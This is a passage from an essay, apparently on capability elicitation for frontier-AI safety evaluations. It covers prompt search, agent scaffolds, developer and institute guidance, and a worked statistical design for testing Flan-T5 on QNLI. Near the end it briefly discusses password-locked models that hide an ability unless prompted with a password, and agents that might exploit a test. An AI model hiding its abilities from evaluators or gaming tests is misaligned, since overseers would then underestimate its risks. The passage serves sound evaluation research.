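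At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no "easy ways the model performance could be dramatically improved". An evaluator who had tried only the fixed template on QNLI could honestly declare this, even though a simple greedy search would have added almost 18 points. METR therefore suggests that another team try to beat the result, and that evaluators test their procedure on a password-locked model. It describes the guidelines as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small team could do this much elicitation within a month. It warns that the result may still be too low if evaluators miss a fixable failure, or too high if they dismiss a real failure as fixable.

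The UK's AI Security Institute tells its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. Its checklist includes "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance". Researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which would let readers see how many attempts the best score was chosen from.

Developers have made similar promises. Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR lists among the common elements an intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". It is harder to check what developers do in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report with the Code's standard.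 The measures it records include allowing flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and counting a success in any of five attempts.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the published account of the model's safety testing, OpenAI counts refusals as successes because training the model to refuse some requests can make it look less capable. OpenAI describes the result as "a conservative upper bound on performance" in a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

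Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper bound on the effect of refusals, but not on the effect of the prompt. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong. Its adjusted score is 70. If a better prompt would correct 15 of the 30 wrong answers, the model could score as high as 85, counting the 10 refused questions as correct.

### Do results from small classifiers apply to frontier models?

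The lower-bound argument doesn't depend on the model, so it applies to a frontier agent as much as to Flan-T5. The size of the gap probably does differ between models. A model that reasons before answering may work out the intended task from a clumsy prompt. Aali and colleagues measured a gap of only 1.3 points for o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro. Five extra tokens also seem unlikely to have much effect on a task that runs to millions of tokens.

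Agents, however, have another source of variation in the scaffold, the program that runs a model as an agent. It supplies the tools, controls what the model sees and organises the work into steps. Starace tested three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks involving web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One, ReAct, alternates between thinking and acting. Another writes a plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points.

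| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 20 | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not stated | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The software fault mainly affected the structured scaffolds, so counting the affected runs as failures halved the measured gain. Under METR's guidelines, such a fault is a spurious failure, which supports using the larger figure.

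Some of the 28 points may come from the search tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work, because ReAct kept its own web browser while the other two used a different search tool. The difference between the best and worst scores also can't be negative, so its confidence interval will nearly always exclude zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good. The small gap for GPT-5.5 may therefore be noise.

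Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, so the experiment is limited evidence about reasoning models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports contrary results. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR compared them with its simpler general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, by resampling the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

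The choice of scaffold may still matter, and the best one may depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for use with a person available to check the work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user.

Much larger gaps have appeared when the starting point was weak. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues, who report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. These results most likely mean that a careful general-purpose set-up can come close to a specialised one, while a careless set-up can miss much of what a model is able to do. In small models too, the gain depended heavily on how badly the starting prompt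 suited the model. The size of a gain on Flan-T5, or the ranking of greedy and evolutionary search there, does not predict how much a frontier agent would gain.

### Does a prompt tuned on labelled answers count as elicitation?

Accuracy gained through prompt search arguably counts as part of a model's capability, because anyone with the same labelled examples could run the same search. If a misuser could run a few thousand queries on 64 labelled examples, an evaluation that omits prompt search underestimates the risk. A short prompt also carries too little information to teach a model a difficult task, so the gain probably comes from abilities the model already had.

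Prompt search could overstate what a misuser would get from a model, because the gain may depend on labeled answers, which misusers lack for many dangerous tasks. Someone trying to design a new weapon, for example, has no answer key for comparing 3,000 prompts. Long instructions can also contain knowledge that the model did not have, such as a page of advice based on the model's mistakes, and the score then measures the model and the advice together.

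METR's guidelines suggest a way to distinguish real failures from those that evaluators may fix in the prompt. If a model fails because it lacks a few generally useful facts, such as today's date or how its tools work, evaluators may put them in every prompt. If it fails because it lacks a hint that applies only to a particular task, that is a real failure. By this standard, adding "put the final answer on the last line" counts as elicitation, but adding a chemical formula needed for one test question does not.

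A meaningless string such as "leider respectively read grey respectively" contains no usable fact, so this test doesn't settle how to classify it. It is better to report what a user would need to reach a given accuracy. Someone with a few dozen labelled examples and about 3,000 queries can get 80% on QNLI from Flan-T5 base, but the evidence supports only 62% for someone with no labelled examples. An evaluator can then choose the figure that fits the person who might use the model. The AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction when it uses elicitation to represent misusers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources.

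### A worked evaluation design

The following design would test whether Flan-T5 base can pass the 75% threshold on QNLI, and how much of any gain comes from the search algorithm. The evaluator writes down the threshold, methods and budget before the first run, following the kind of pre-registration that Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval*.

The evaluator uses QNLI's official validation set of 5,463 examples only for testing. It draws five separate samples of 64 labelled examples from the training data, each with equal numbers from each class. Half of each sample is used to prune the token pool and the other half to choose among prompts. Every method uses the same five samples. Repeating the search on five samples shows how much the results depend on the labelled examples, and it gives greedy search five runs instead of one.

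Pruning takes about 1,900 queries per sample, and the three searches share the resulting pool of 200 tokens. Each search then gets 3,400 queries.

| Method | Queries per sample after pruning | Final prompts tested | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0 | 1 | What a user gets without labels or search |
| Fixed prompt with a fitted threshold | 1 | 5 | How much of the gain is only a correction of label bias |
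| Best of 3,400 random five-token prompts | 3,400 | 5 | What trying many prompts adds |
| Greedy search with a beam of four | 3,400 | 5 | What building prompts token by token adds |
| Evolutionary search, 34 rounds of 100 prompts | 3,400 | 5 | What recombining good prompts adds |

The random strings are the most important control. They come from the pruned pool, so they already include the benefit of pruning. To measure that benefit, an evaluator can add another 3,400 strings from the whole vocabulary.

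Each search returns the prompt that did best on its 32 selection examples, and the evaluator tests only that one. The fixed prompt with a fitted threshold counts as a separate result for each sample, so the test set is used 21 times in all. With 21 chances to pass by luck, the alarm level has to be a little above 75%. If the true accuracy is exactly 75%, one score has a standard error of 0.59 points. Dividing a 5% risk of a false alarm equally among 21 tests gives a margin of 2.8 standard errors:

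$$75 + 2.8 \times 0.59 \approx 76.7$$

A single result above 76.7% is then enough to conclude that the model can pass. The prompt that greedy search found in 2023 scored 80.1%, which would have been sufficient.

Deciding which algorithm is better requires a different calculation. For each of the five samples, the evaluator subtracts the random control's score from greedy search's score, then averages the five differences. With five samples, the average must be at least about 2.8 times its standard error to be statistically significant. This multiple matches the margin above only by coincidence. The evaluator compares evolutionary search with the random control in the same way.

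The three searches use 51,000 queries over the five samples, and pruning adds about 9,300. At the speed that Zhou and colleagues recorded on SST-2, everything including the final tests would take about 20 minutes on one graphics card, though QNLI's longer texts would slow it down. Repeating the whole design with three hand-written templates is worthwhile because it would show whether the result depends on one template, and it would take only about an hour and raise the alarm level only to 76.9%.

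The report should list all 21 scores, including any below the fixed prompt's score, and give the queries, labelled examples and computing time used for each. The AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends reporting at least accuracy and its standard error for tasks with right and wrong answers. The report should also give the range over the five samples alongside these figures.

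The same plan would work for a frontier agent with some changes. The candidates would be whole instructions and scaffolds, and the random control would be a model that proposes instructions without seeing any scores. Cost is better measured in dollars, since one attempt may take millions of tokens. Someone also has to read the successful transcripts to check that the agent solved the task without exploiting the test. If the evaluator can fine-tune the model, the table should also include fine-tuning as a method, because the circuit-broken models resisted prompting on code.

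If no score passes the alarm level, the evaluator can report that none of the methods found a way past the threshold with the stated resources. Running the same methods on a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, would show how often they miss an ability the model has. If they recover it in only half of the trials, and the evaluator initially gave the tested model a 50% chance of being able to pass the threshold, that chance is still one in three when no score passes the alarm level.
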